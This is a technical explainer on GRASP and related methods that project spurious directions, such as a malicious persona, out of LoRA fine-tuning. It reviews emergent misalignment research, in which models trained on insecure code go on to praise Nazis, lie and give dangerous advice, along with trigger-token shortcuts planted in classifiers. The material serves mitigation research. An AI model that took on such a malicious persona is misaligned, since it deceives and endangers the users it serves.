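# Projecting spurious directions out of LoRA fine-tuning

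## What can a LoRA adapter learn besides its task?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples of one particular job. The examples nearly always carry something besides the job, such as the tone or opinions of whoever wrote them, and the model can learn that too. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a very common way to fine-tune that takes little compute. It keeps everything the model learns during fine-tuning in small matrices that an engineer can take apart afterwards. A family of methods uses this by fine-tuning a model once normally, picking out the largest directions of change, and then training again from the start while subtracting those directions from every training step. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) proposed the central example, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal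 of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. GRASP assumes that the largest direction holds the unwanted trait and that most of the job lies in other directions.

### Weights, gradients and the adapter

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a grid of numbers that turns an input vector x (the model's internal representation of a piece of text at some layer) into an output vector y = Wx, which later layers use. To train the model on an example, the training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gave the correct text a low probability. It then computes the gradient, a grid of the same shape as W in which each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if the matching entry of W increased. The optimiser then moves each entry of W a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

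If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output y, then the gradient with respect to the matrix for a single input x is δxᵀ. *TokenScanner* (2026), a paper on hidden triggers in adapters for image generators, uses this form for LoRA updates. After a step against this gradient, an input that resembles x produces an output shifted in the direction −δ, which lowers the loss. Thousands of such steps add up to the update ΔW, the difference between the matrix after fine-tuning and before it.

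Full fine-tuning lets every entry of W move. LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ is a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, so it has 25 million entries. For an adapter of rank 32, B is 5,000 × 32 and A is 32 × 5,000, so together they have 320,000 entries. Training changes only these entries. The product BA is the adapter, and it equals ΔW up to a constant scaling factor. A weight matrix with an adapter is called a LoRA site, and a large model usually has hundreds of them.

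The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. For an adapter of rank r there are at most r of them:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each u and each v is a vector of length one, and the singular values σ give the sizes of the pieces. For an input x, the first piece adds σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ to the output. The factor v₁·x measures how much of the direction v₁ the input contains, so the piece responds to v₁ and moves the output along u₁. If σ₁ is 2 and the input contains 0.5 of v₁, the output moves by one unit along u₁. The piece adds nothing for an input at right angles to v₁. If nearly every prompt contained v₁, the piece would therefore push nearly every answer the same way. The decomposition orders the pieces only by size, so it takes experiments to tell whether the largest one belongs to the task or to something learned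 along with it.

### Insecure code and its educational twin

A shortcut here means a feature or trait that accompanies the task in the training data but is not part of the task. In the best-known case in language models, reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes. The users in the training examples had not asked for holes, and the answers did not mention them. The trained models wrote insecure code, but they also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

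Two control datasets help locate the cause. One has the same requests with secure code as the answers. The other, the educational version, keeps the insecure answers but changes the user's message to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original work. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later repeated the comparison on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with three training runs per dataset and eight open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?". After training on insecure code, 57.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on the educational version. A second round with a slightly different selection of prompts gave 35.8% and 0.6%. The rate for insecure code evidently varies a good deal between experiments, but it was far higher than the rate for the educational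 version in both.

Because the assistant's answers are the same in the two datasets, the shortcut cannot lie in the code as such. It lies in what the code implies about its writer. A hidden flaw that nobody requested suggests bad intent, and a requested one does not. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues turn this into an account of why the effect spreads. A pretrained model can write in many voices, or personas, and its probability of giving answer y to prompt x is a sum over them:

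P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x)

The second factor, the weight of persona p, normally depends on the prompt, so a question about software security favors a different persona than a child's question does. If every training example fits a persona who conceals flaws on purpose, fine-tuning raises the weight of that persona for all prompts, even those about history or marriage. This is an interpretation. The educational control is consistent with it, but also with any other account in which the apparent intent behind the code matters.

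The control is also less clean than the headline numbers suggest, because educational framing removes most of the misalignment where the effect is strong but does not bring it to zero everywhere. When Dubiński and colleagues put their test questions in classroom language like that of the educational training data, the GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The same wording had almost no effect on GPT-4o. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which educational training left misalignment significantly above the level of the untouched model. In the paper's own experiments, misalignment rates did not distinguish the two datasets at all.

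Nor does insecure code misalign every model. Betley's group saw the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on 5,400 examples in each of 12 open models and compared insecure with secure code. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both of their training runs. So an adapter can certainly pick up this shortcut, but a null result in a small model is unsurprising, and anyone who tests a remedy first has to show that there was something to remedy. (Gilligan-Lee and colleagues test GRASP on insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter coding model.)

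Two findings suggest that a model can learn the task without the shortcut, as any method for removing only the shortcut assumes. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the educational version learn to write insecure code but do not generalise from it in the same way. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the skill usually appeared before the misalignment. In one run, the largest model had acquired 93% of its final ability to write insecure code by step 8 of 40, with no measurable misalignment yet.

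### A single date in a film review

Insecure code is hard to study closely because nobody can point to the shortcut in the text. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), a group based at Brown University, created a shortcut that can be identified. They inserted extra tokens (dates, country names or HTML tags) into ordinary text-classification datasets, but only in training texts of one class, so the token predicts the label despite having no bearing on the content. The datasets were IMDB film reviews, financial texts, common-sense questions and short biographies. The models ranged from Snowflake's 22-million-parameter text encoder to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, and the adapters had rank 1, 16, 32 or 64.

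*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, an honours thesis (Mateos Salles, 2026), gives the fullest results. In the experiment with the clearest effect, the adapter had rank 64 and every training text of one class contained a single inserted date. Mateos Salles then inserted a date into each of the 25,000 test texts, and the model assigned 24,686 of them to the class that had contained dates in training. When the other class had contained the dates, the model assigned 24,488 texts to that class. A model trained without inserted dates split the test texts 14,003 to 10,997.

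When every text of one class contains a date and no text of the other does, a model can classify the reviews by the date alone, so this experiment shows the effect a perfect correlation can have. The runs in which only half of the texts in the class received tokens are closer to real data. For these runs, the thesis reports a gap, which is the accuracy on test texts that contain the token minus the accuracy on clean ones, in percentage points. A large gap means that the model relies on the token. The table gives the gaps for a 335-million-parameter Snowflake encoder on film reviews. "Light" means one inserted token per affected text, and "heavy" means inserted tokens equal to 10% of the text's length.

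| Injection | Token | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Country | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| Light | HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Light | Date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Heavy | Country | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| Heavy | HTML tag | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Heavy | Date | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

Mateos Salles calls the relation between rank and robustness non-monotonic, but at each level of injection the gap moves in one direction as rank rises. Under light injection, a higher rank tends to make the model rely more on the token, except with dates, while under heavy injection it makes the model rely on it less. The heavy-injection pattern is consistent for film reviews, where all six models had a smaller gap at rank 64 than at rank 1, but less so for the other datasets. Across all four datasets, the gap shrank in 14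 of the thesis's 21 combinations of model and dataset, and for the biographies it grew in three cases out of four.

The thesis's explanation is that an inserted token pushes the model's internal representation in the same direction in every text, so one dimension of the adapter is enough to capture it, whereas the real task needs many. Under heavy injection, the model soon learns all it can from the token, and a higher rank leaves room for the task. That seems plausible. The explanation for light injection is weaker. If one dimension already captures the shortcut, it is not obvious why 63 more should strengthen it. Mateos Salles presents the explanation as a consistent set of assumptions rather than a proof.

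Slow learning at low rank probably also explains some of the heavy-injection effect. After 500 training steps, the 22-million-parameter encoder had a gap of 20.14 points at rank 1 and 6.97 at rank 64. After 30,000 steps, the gap was 5.27 at rank 1 and 4.34 at rank 64, so longer training removed most of the difference between ranks but did not remove the shortcut.

The weakness also appears in full fine-tuning, which left gaps of between 1.46 and 14.79 points in five models trained on film reviews with inserted tokens. LoRA adds a low-rank update in which one can look for the shortcut. These experiments also differ somewhat from the insecure code case, because the Brown models sort texts into a few classes. Mateos Salles and colleagues leave open how inserted tokens would affect a model that generates text.

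### The aim of projection

Developers can relabel the affected examples, or give more weight to examples where the shortcut and the task lead to different answers, but only if they know what the shortcut is. Nobody was looking for hostility towards humans in a set of programming answers until models trained on them displayed it. Cleaning the data without knowing the shortcut helps only partly. When the Brown group had language models paraphrase texts with inserted tokens, the success rate of manipulation fell from 50.1% to 18.8%, but dates and country names tended to remain in the paraphrased texts.

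Projection works on the update instead of the data. The adapter should still learn the task, here writing code with security holes, without building any new reliance on the shortcut. The pretrained model's existing representation of the trait should stay intact, since a model needs some representation of malicious intent to recognise an attack or write a villain's lines. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues emphasise this last point. They want to remove the correlation that the fine-tuning data introduced, and they object to activation ablation, which deletes a direction from the model's internal activations, because it also deletes what the pretrained model may have used that direction for.

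A person still has to decide which trait counts as the shortcut. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then used both on unrelated prompts. One developer might want to keep only the capitals and another only the Spanish. Their training data would be identical, so a method that selects directions by size alone would give them the same model.

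## Why might a shortcut dominate the adapter's update?

Picking directions by size makes sense only if there is reason to expect the shortcut in the largest one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a shortcut, such as a malicious persona, pushes the weights the same way in every training example, while the task pushes them in different ways for different examples. Over thousands of examples, the common push adds up and the varied ones partly cancel. They formalize this argument as a theorem that relies on three assumptions about gradients.

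### Splitting each gradient

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training example i with respect to the full weight matrix at one LoRA site. The theory writes it as the sum of a shortcut part and a task part:

gᵢ = Sᵢ + Tᵢ

Nobody can observe the two parts separately in a real model, so the theory has to assume what they look like. It takes the shortcut part to have the same direction in every example:

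Sᵢ = αᵢu_Sv_Sᵀ

Here u_S and v_S are fixed unit vectors, and only the strength αᵢ, a positive number with average ᾱ_S, differs between examples. In the insecure-code case, v_S could be a feature that nearly every prompt shares, and u_S the output that favours a malicious persona. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite 2025 work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found a single direction in a model's activations whose removal neutralised emergent misalignment across several fine-tunes. That supports a common u_S, since a layer's outputs feed the activations, but it is weaker evidence for a common v_S. For political slant, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue only that left versus right is a single axis.

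The task part consists of an average μ_T and a remainder ξᵢ that varies randomly between examples and averages to zero:

Tᵢ = μ_T + ξᵢ

The total size of μ_T is its Frobenius norm ‖μ_T‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. The theory assumes that μ_T has r_T singular directions of roughly equal size, so none is larger than ‖μ_T‖_F/√r_T. If a task has total size 2 and 16 such directions, each direction has a size of only 0.5.

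Gilligan-Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to the variety of their datasets. Insecure code, for example, ranges from database attacks and buffer overflows to hard-coded passwords and weak cryptography. Suppose a dataset has 16 equally common kinds of flaw, and each pushes the weights by 2 along its own direction. Averaged over the dataset, the push along each direction is only 2/16, or 0.125, because 15 of every 16 examples contribute nothing to it. A push of 2 that occurs in every example keeps its full size. Averaging therefore favors whatever the examples share over what varies between them. If the task also has a shared component, such as answering in code rather than prose, the argument gives no reason to expect that component to be smaller than the shortcut.

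The remaining assumption is that "spurious means surprising". Text to which the model already assigns high probability produces small gradients. A pretrained model can write code but assigns low probability to a coding assistant sabotaging its users, so training has to install that association, and its gradient should be large. In the main text, the condition is that ᾱ_S is much larger than ‖μ_T‖_F. This could also explain the educational dataset. The model already assigns high probability to a teacher's manner in a security class, so an educational persona can appear in every example and still change the weights little.

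Tan and colleagues provide independent evidence that surprise matters. They added a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each training example, then left it out when they tested the model. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from insecure code. A placebo modelled on another working instruction, but without its mention of errors in the code, did not help. They also taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob." suppressed the Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The equivalent instruction for Alice, a character who answers in capitals, worked less well. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that draw out more of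 the bad trait before training leave less of it afterwards. These experiments measured behaviour and the probabilities of answers, so it remains an inference that surprise produces a large gradient along one direction at a LoRA site.

### A bound on the alignment

Suppose that ΔW is simply the sum of the gradients of N training examples. (The learning rate and the sign do not affect which direction is largest.) Then

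ΔW = Nᾱ_Su_Sv_Sᵀ + Nμ_T + E

where E collects the random remainders. Because these are independent and average to zero, E grows only in proportion to √N, while the other terms grow in proportion to N. Let u₁ and v₁ be the top singular direction of ΔW. Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on how well it matches the shortcut:

(u₁·u_S)(v₁·v_S) ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖_F/(ᾱ_S√r_T) − noise

A product of 1 means both vectors match exactly. The noise term is of order τ/(ᾱ_S√N), where τ is the typical size of ξᵢ and N is the number of examples, so it shrinks with more data. The medical-advice dataset has 7,049 examples, so √N is about 84, and with ᾱ_S = 5 even a τ of 20 gives a noise term of order 0.05.

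The proof squeezes the largest singular value between two bounds. It uses the fact that, for any matrix M and any vectors u and v of length one, uᵀMv is at most σ₁(M), the largest singular value of M, and that the top singular pair attains this maximum. Start with u_S and v_S, which need not be the top pair. The shortcut term contributes Nᾱ_S. The task term may pull the other way, but it cannot subtract more than its own largest singular value. Leaving out the noise,

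σ₁(ΔW) ≥ Nᾱ_S − N‖μ_T‖_F/√r_T

Now take the actual top pair, for which u₁ᵀΔWv₁ equals σ₁(ΔW). The shortcut term contributes Nᾱ_S times the product of the alignments, and the task term again contributes at most its largest singular value:

σ₁(ΔW) ≤ Nᾱ_S(u₁·u_S)(v₁·v_S) + N‖μ_T‖_F/√r_T

The lower bound cannot exceed the upper bound, so combining them and dividing by Nᾱ_S gives the theorem. The factor of 2 appears because the task term enters both bounds.

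Suppose ᾱ_S is 5, ‖μ_T‖_F is 2, and there is no noise. If the task has 16 equal directions, the bound is 1 − 4/(5 × 4) = 0.8. If it has one, the bound is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, which guarantees very little. The bound covers the worst case, though. If the single task direction were at right angles to the shortcut on both the input and output sides, the top direction would be exactly the shortcut, because 5 is larger than 2.

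Under the main text's surprise condition, task complexity matters little, because a shortcut that outweighs the entire task will be the largest direction whether or not the task is complex. If "much larger" means ten times as large, the bound is already 0.8 for a task with a single direction, and 16 directions raise it only to 0.95.

### Shortcuts with several directions

An appendix by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extends the theory to a persona that needs k directions instead of one, and relaxes the condition. The shortcut part becomes αᵢA_S, where A_S is a fixed matrix of rank k whose largest singular value is 1 and whose smallest is s_k. Now ᾱ_S s_k only has to be much larger than ‖μ_T‖_F/√r_T, the size of one task direction, and than τ/√N. The complexity of the task does matter here. A shortcut of strength 2 would fail the main text's condition against a task of total size 4, but if the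 task has 64 equal directions, each has a size of 0.5, and the shortcut is four times as large. However, even the weakest of the k shortcut directions has to meet the relaxed condition.

Theorem 3 states the result in terms of a ratio ε, which compares the task and noise with the weakest shortcut direction:

ε = ‖μ_T‖_F/(ᾱ_Ss_k√r_T) + a noise term

For ε below 1, the sine of the largest angle between the true shortcut subspace and the top k singular directions is at most ε/(1 − ε), on both the input and output sides. For ε below one half, the singular values must also drop after the kth, and a rule for choosing k uses this drop. The theorem guarantees recovery of the subspace but not of the individual axes within it, so it can't be used to identify which direction in a three-dimensional persona represents, say, hostility.

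To prove the case k = 1, let R be everything in ΔW except the shortcut term. The largest singular value of R is at most εNᾱ_S. Adding R to the shortcut term lowers the largest singular value by at most that amount, so σ₁(ΔW) is at least Nᾱ_S(1 − ε). By definition, ΔWv₁ = σ₁u₁. The shortcut term only produces output along u_S, so the part of σ₁u₁ perpendicular to u_S must come from R, and its length is at most εNᾱ_S. Dividing by σ₁ shows that the sine of the angle between u₁ and u_S is at most ε/(1 − ε).

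This bound is tighter than the one in Theorem 1, even for a task with a single direction. In the example with ᾱ_S = 5, a task with 16 directions gives ε = 0.1 and a sine of at most 0.11, so the product of the alignments is at least 0.99, compared with 0.8 from Theorem 1. A task with one direction gives ε = 0.4 and a product of at least 0.56, compared with 0.2.

### The measured spectra

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report a gap after the first singular value in all their datasets. They give figures for two rank-16 adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with 196 LoRA sites. In the adapter trained on bad medical advice, σ₁ is on average 2.3 times σ₂ and accounts for 60.2% of the variance (the sum of the squared singular values). In the one trained on right-leaning financial posts, the ratio averages 2.8 and the share 63.4%. The medical site with the clearest gap, in layer 14, has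 a ratio of 7. After the first singular value, each is only 1.1 to 1.4 times the next. They interpret the first direction as the persona and the remaining directions, whose singular values decline smoothly, as the task.

Theorem 3 allows a check on how much such gaps can guarantee, although the paper does not carry it out. With k = 1, the proof gives σ₁ ≥ Nᾱ_S(1 − ε) and σ₂ ≤ Nᾱ_Sε, so

σ₁/σ₂ ≥ (1 − ε)/ε

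A measured ratio therefore sets a minimum for ε, and the guaranteed sine ε/(1 − ε) cannot be smaller than σ₂/σ₁.

| Site with the ratio of | σ₁/σ₂ | Smallest possible ε | Best guaranteed sine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The medical average | 2.3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 26° |
| The political average | 2.8 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 21° |
| The best medical site | 7 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 8° |

At a site with the average medical ratio, the theorem allows the top direction to be 26 degrees away from the shortcut on each side, even if all the assumptions hold. The real error could be much smaller. The guarantee could also be weaker than the table shows, since a large ratio is compatible with a larger ε.

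If σ₁ holds 60.2% of the variance, the other 15 directions together are √(39.8/60.2), or about 0.8, times as large as the first. So if the tail is the task, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest, the shortcut is not much larger than the whole task, and the argument has to rest on the weaker condition. The 15 directions in the tail shrink by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 each time, so the ratio of their total size to the largest is the same as for two to five equal directions. With r_T in that range, the task's largest direction is the task's total size divided by about 1.4 to 2.3, compared with 4 in the example with 16 directions. This estimate is rough because of noise in the tail and the adapter's limited rank, but the measured task looks much less spread out than the list of security flaws suggests.

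### Sums of gradients and trained adapters

Both theorems treat ΔW as a sum of full gradients with the same average throughout training. A LoRA adapter cannot literally be such a sum, if only because it has at most 16 or 32 directions, while thousands of varied gradients would add up to many more. He and Fan (2026), in *LoRA-GA²*, work out what it is instead. If the matrix A stays at its random starting value A₀ and plain gradient descent changes only B, then after n steps

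ΔW = −ηc²(G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ)A₀ᵀA₀

where each G is a full gradient, η is the learning rate and c is LoRA's scaling factor. The update is the sum of gradients after a random filter of low rank. When both matrices train, He and Fan prove that the same expression is the leading term as long as B starts at zero and the steps are few and small. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) cites earlier work in which A did remain nearly frozen during fine-tuning, while B changed significantly.

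The filter turns u_Sv_Sᵀ into u_S(A₀ᵀA₀v_S)ᵀ, which preserves the shortcut's output direction but changes its input direction. Every input direction of BA lies in the span of A's rows. For a matrix with 5,000 inputs and an adapter of rank 32, a random 32-dimensional subspace contains on average only 32/5,000 of the squared length of any given vector, so the best possible match with v_S is typically about √(32/5,000), or 0.08. If A stayed frozen, the product in Theorem 1 could not come close to 1, however surprising the shortcut was, and v₁ would reflect the random starting matrix as much as the data.

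In practice, training does change A, and A's gradient contains v_S, so A's rows can turn towards v_S. *LoRA-One* (2025) proves for a linear model that LoRA's update comes to align with a single full gradient taken at the start of training, which is close to what GRASP's theory needs. How closely the two align in a language model has to be measured. On present evidence, the theory gives better grounds for trusting u₁ than v₁.

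Gradients also change during training. In an invented example, the shortcut's gradient starts at 5 and halves every 10 steps, while the gradient of the largest task direction starts at 0.5 and halves every 200. The shortcut's accumulated gradient levels off at about 75. The task direction's total passes it after about 210 steps and eventually reaches about 145. The direction with the largest gradient at the start is therefore not always the largest in the final update, which also depends on how far the weights have to move and how long the gradient lasts.

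He and Fan use a simple quadratic model to quantify the error from taking every gradient at the starting point. Part of this error is a bias that more data cannot remove. In their model, the gradient shrinks without changing direction, so the largest direction would stay the same. It could change if the shortcut and task parts of the gradient shrink at different speeds, as in the invented example.

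Ordinary fine-tuning does not automatically satisfy a fixed-gradient approximation, but penalising movement away from the pretrained weights can bring it closer. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa-base, a text encoder with 125 million parameters, using different strengths of this penalty. They compared each adapted model with a linearised model, which keeps the gradients of the outputs at their pretrained values. On a grammar task, the distance between the two models' outputs fell from 1.47 without the penalty to 1.06 with the strongest one. On film-review sentiment it fell from 2.79 to 1.71, although weak penalties first increased it. The strongest penalty also reduced accuracy, most clearly on the grammar task, where it fell from 79.7% to 74.6%. Even the linearised model does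 not keep its loss gradients fixed, because they shrink as its predictions improve.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how a network that quickly learns to classify examples by one feature gets little further gradient from those examples, and so never learns the other features. Whether this helps or hurts the shortcut depends on the dataset. In film reviews where a date gives away the class, it would keep the shortcut dominant. A malicious persona, however, does not determine which line of code comes next, so the gradients for the code should continue long after the model has learned the persona.

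Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learning to write insecure code usually acquired the skill before they became misaligned, which also fits poorly with the surprise assumption. If the persona had by far the largest gradients from the beginning, we would expect the misalignment to come first. However, the weights may move towards the persona early, with the model's answers to unrelated questions changing only once the shift passes some threshold. Measuring the direction in successive checkpoints would show whether this happens.

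GRASP's experiments also use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Larger gradients therefore do not produce proportionally larger steps, and step size depends more on how consistent the gradients are. This may well favour a gradient component that is the same in every example, but the mechanism differs from the one in the theorems.

### Dominant directions without a planted shortcut

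The theorems show that the assumptions imply a spectral gap, but they don't establish the converse, and dominant directions are common in adapters that nobody trained to have a shortcut. In *PoLAR*, Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on commonsense-reasoning tasks with rank-32 adapters. They measured the stable rank, ‖ΔW‖_F² divided by σ₁², which ranges from 1 for an update with a single direction to 32 for one with 32 equal directions. It was close to 1 in many layers, and in one case it was 1.06, so the top direction held 94% of the variance. They found similarly low values in adapters that other developers had released.

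GRASP's medical adapter is less concentrated than that. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that σ₁/‖ΔW‖_F averages 0.718 over its sites, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 1.9 and about 52% of the variance. (They also report a somewhat higher figure of 60.2% for the variance, but averages over very uneven sites can differ in this way.) So the gaps are real, but they don't indicate that anything unusual happened in training. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports a related pattern for full fine-tuning, where the updates have many directions but are far more concentrated in the top ones than random noise would be.

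The directions can even be consistent across a network. *Spectral Surgery* (2026) examined a Qwen3-8B adapter trained on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. Some modules write to the residual stream, the running representation to which each layer adds its output. In these modules, the top output direction was highly similar from layer to layer. One would expect a persona to produce a coherent signal like this throughout the model, and here it appeared after ordinary instruction training.

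Each input x contributes a gradient δxᵀ. If all inputs share a large common component x̄, their summed gradient contains the rank-one piece (δ₁ + δ₂ + …)x̄ᵀ. This piece captures the average change needed in the outputs, such as a persona, a format or a typical answer length. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) proves a more detailed version for two-layer networks. Under its assumptions, one or two rank-one pieces dominate the gradient, even without a shortcut. One depends on the part of the targets that the network does not yet predict, and the other lies along the direction in which the input data vary most.

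Instruction data also have a uniform tone and format, which the model plausibly learns alongside the task, just as it learns a persona. This fits the idea that the largest direction holds what the examples share. But a developer who fine-tunes a model to answer in a fixed format usually wants to keep that format. Not every experiment on the top directions supports GRASP's interpretation, either. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii reduced models' reliance on shortcuts by keeping the top directions and discarding the rest.

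## How are the directions to remove identified?

The procedures for choosing a direction differ mainly in how much a developer has to know about the shortcut beforehand. GRASP needs only the training data and the compute for an extra fine-tuning run. Other procedures need answers that a judge has sorted into good and bad, or pairs of examples from someone who already knows what the unwanted trait looks like. (A developer can also take a persona subspace from the frozen pretrained model, or trusted directions from a short warm-up on clean data.)

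### The top pair from a naive fine-tune

In GRASP's first stage, the developer fine-tunes the model normally with LoRA for one or more epochs (passes through the data), so the adapter learns the shortcut along with the task. In the second stage, the developer computes the SVD of the update BA at every LoRA site and saves only the top pair of singular vectors, u₁ and v₁. The developer then discards the adapter and trains a new one, starting from BA = 0 and keeping the saved pairs fixed. The coding model that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained on insecure code has 64 layers with seven adapted matrices each, which gives 448 pairs. GRASP treats every site separately, so if the top direction held the shortcut at some sites and the task at others, GRASP would remove both.

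The SVD takes little time even in a large model, because B and A are thin. For an adapter of rank 32, the script can write B as Q_BR_B and Aᵀ as Q_AR_A, where the columns of each Q have length one and are at right angles to each other, and each R is a 32 × 32 matrix. Then

BA = Q_B(R_BR_Aᵀ)Q_Aᵀ

and the script only has to decompose the 32 × 32 matrix in the middle.

The columns of B have no fixed meaning, so reading them directly would be simpler but unreliable. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that BM⁻¹ and MA have the same product as B and A for any invertible matrix M, so very different columns can belong to the same update. The SVD of the product does not depend on M. When σ₁ > σ₂, it determines u₁ and v₁ up to a joint sign change, which leaves u₁v₁ᵀ unchanged.

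A shortcut may need more than one direction, and for that case Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest a rule based on the ratio between neighbouring singular values:

Gⱼ = log(σⱼ/σⱼ₊₁)

The number of directions to remove is the j with the largest Gⱼ, the ratio of the jth singular value to the next. If the singular values were 8, 6, 5, 1.5 and 1.2, the ratios would be 1.3, 1.2, 3.3 and 1.25, and the rule would remove three directions. The search has to stop at a modest j, because the seventeenth singular value of a rank-16 adapter is zero, which would make G₁₆ infinite. In the adapter trained on bad medical advice, the first ratio is on average clearly the largest, so the rule removes one direction.

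Gilligan-Lee and colleagues would trust a gap only if it recurs at the same place across many sites, random splits of the data or nearby checkpoints. They suggest taking the median of Gⱼ over the sites, and they take the lack of a stable gap as a sign that their theory does not apply. This advice is sensible, but they set no threshold for the gap's size. A stable gap also shows only how many directions to remove. It is weak evidence that the first direction is unwanted, because adapters without a planted shortcut often have a dominant first direction too.

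### A comparison with labelled answers

To test whether the top direction is the right one, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared it with v-ref, a direction found using labels. They had the naive model answer questions and a judge model label the answers as aligned or misaligned. v-ref is the difference between the two groups' average activations. They then trained the coding model on insecure code with gradient projection, using one kind of direction or the other. The misalignment figures below exclude incoherent answers, and the task score is the share of vulnerable code completions on 1,000 held-out prompts.

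| Direction removed | Epochs | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive fine-tune) | 2 | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Labelled (v-ref) | 1 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled (v-ref) | 2 | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| Unlabelled (GRASP) | 2 | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| Unlabelled (GRASP) | 3 | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the labelled direction, the second epoch raised the task score almost to the naive model's level, but most of the misalignment came back. Counting incoherent answers, misalignment rose from 1.0% to 9.8%, still far below the naive model's 59.1%. With GRASP, it stayed at zero on both measures. The fairest comparison is between two epochs of v-ref and three of GRASP, because their task scores are within 1.3 points of each other. GRASP clearly does better there. The comparison after one epoch is less informative, because there is no GRASP result for one epoch and 0.6% is only about five of the 800 answers.

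Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the unlabelled direction is at least as informative as the labelled one. That seems right for these two runs, but v-ref may be a weak baseline. A difference between average activations is a single vector, whereas GRASP's projection uses a pair for each matrix, one for the output and one for the input. The description of v-ref does not explain where its input vectors come from. GRASP's pairs also come from the weight updates themselves, so they are better suited to projecting weight gradients, whatever they represent. Since the experiment measures only the outcome of training, it can't show that u₁ represents the malicious persona. It would help to know whether removing some other large direction works equally well.

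### Easy examples as a guide

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EDGE*, also do without labels, but they look for the shortcut in a different place. Their method assumes that a shortcut is easy to learn, so the examples that the model already classifies correctly with confidence are the ones where the shortcut works. At every training step, it computes the ordinary gradient G and a second gradient H, which gives more weight to easy examples. (The paper's introduction describes H as coming from data chosen to emphasise spurious correlations, but the method itself uses the ordinary training data with a different loss.)

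H weights each example's gradient by p^q, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label and q is a constant. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.93 and an example with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.20. H still contains much of the task signal, and training deteriorated when Li and colleagues projected all of H out of G. They therefore split H into two parts first. They treat the direction halfway between G and H as the part the two gradients share, and call the component of H perpendicular to it the bias gradient. They then subtract α times the bias gradient from G. An α of around 0.5 worked best.

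A little algebra shows what this amounts to. If s is the length of H divided by the length of G, the bias gradient equals ½(H − sG), and the corrected gradient is

G − (α/2)(H − sG) = (1 + αs/2)G − (α/2)H

Both G and H are weighted averages of the same per-example gradients, so EDGE is equivalent to reweighting the training examples. With α = 0.5 and s = 0.5, an example's weight is 1.125 − 0.25p^q, which falls from 1.125 for the hardest examples to 0.875 for the easiest. GRASP instead sets the gradient's component along a fixed direction to zero. In EDGE, the ordinary gradient already points away from the bias gradient because the halfway direction lies between G and H, and the subtraction turns the ordinary gradient further away.

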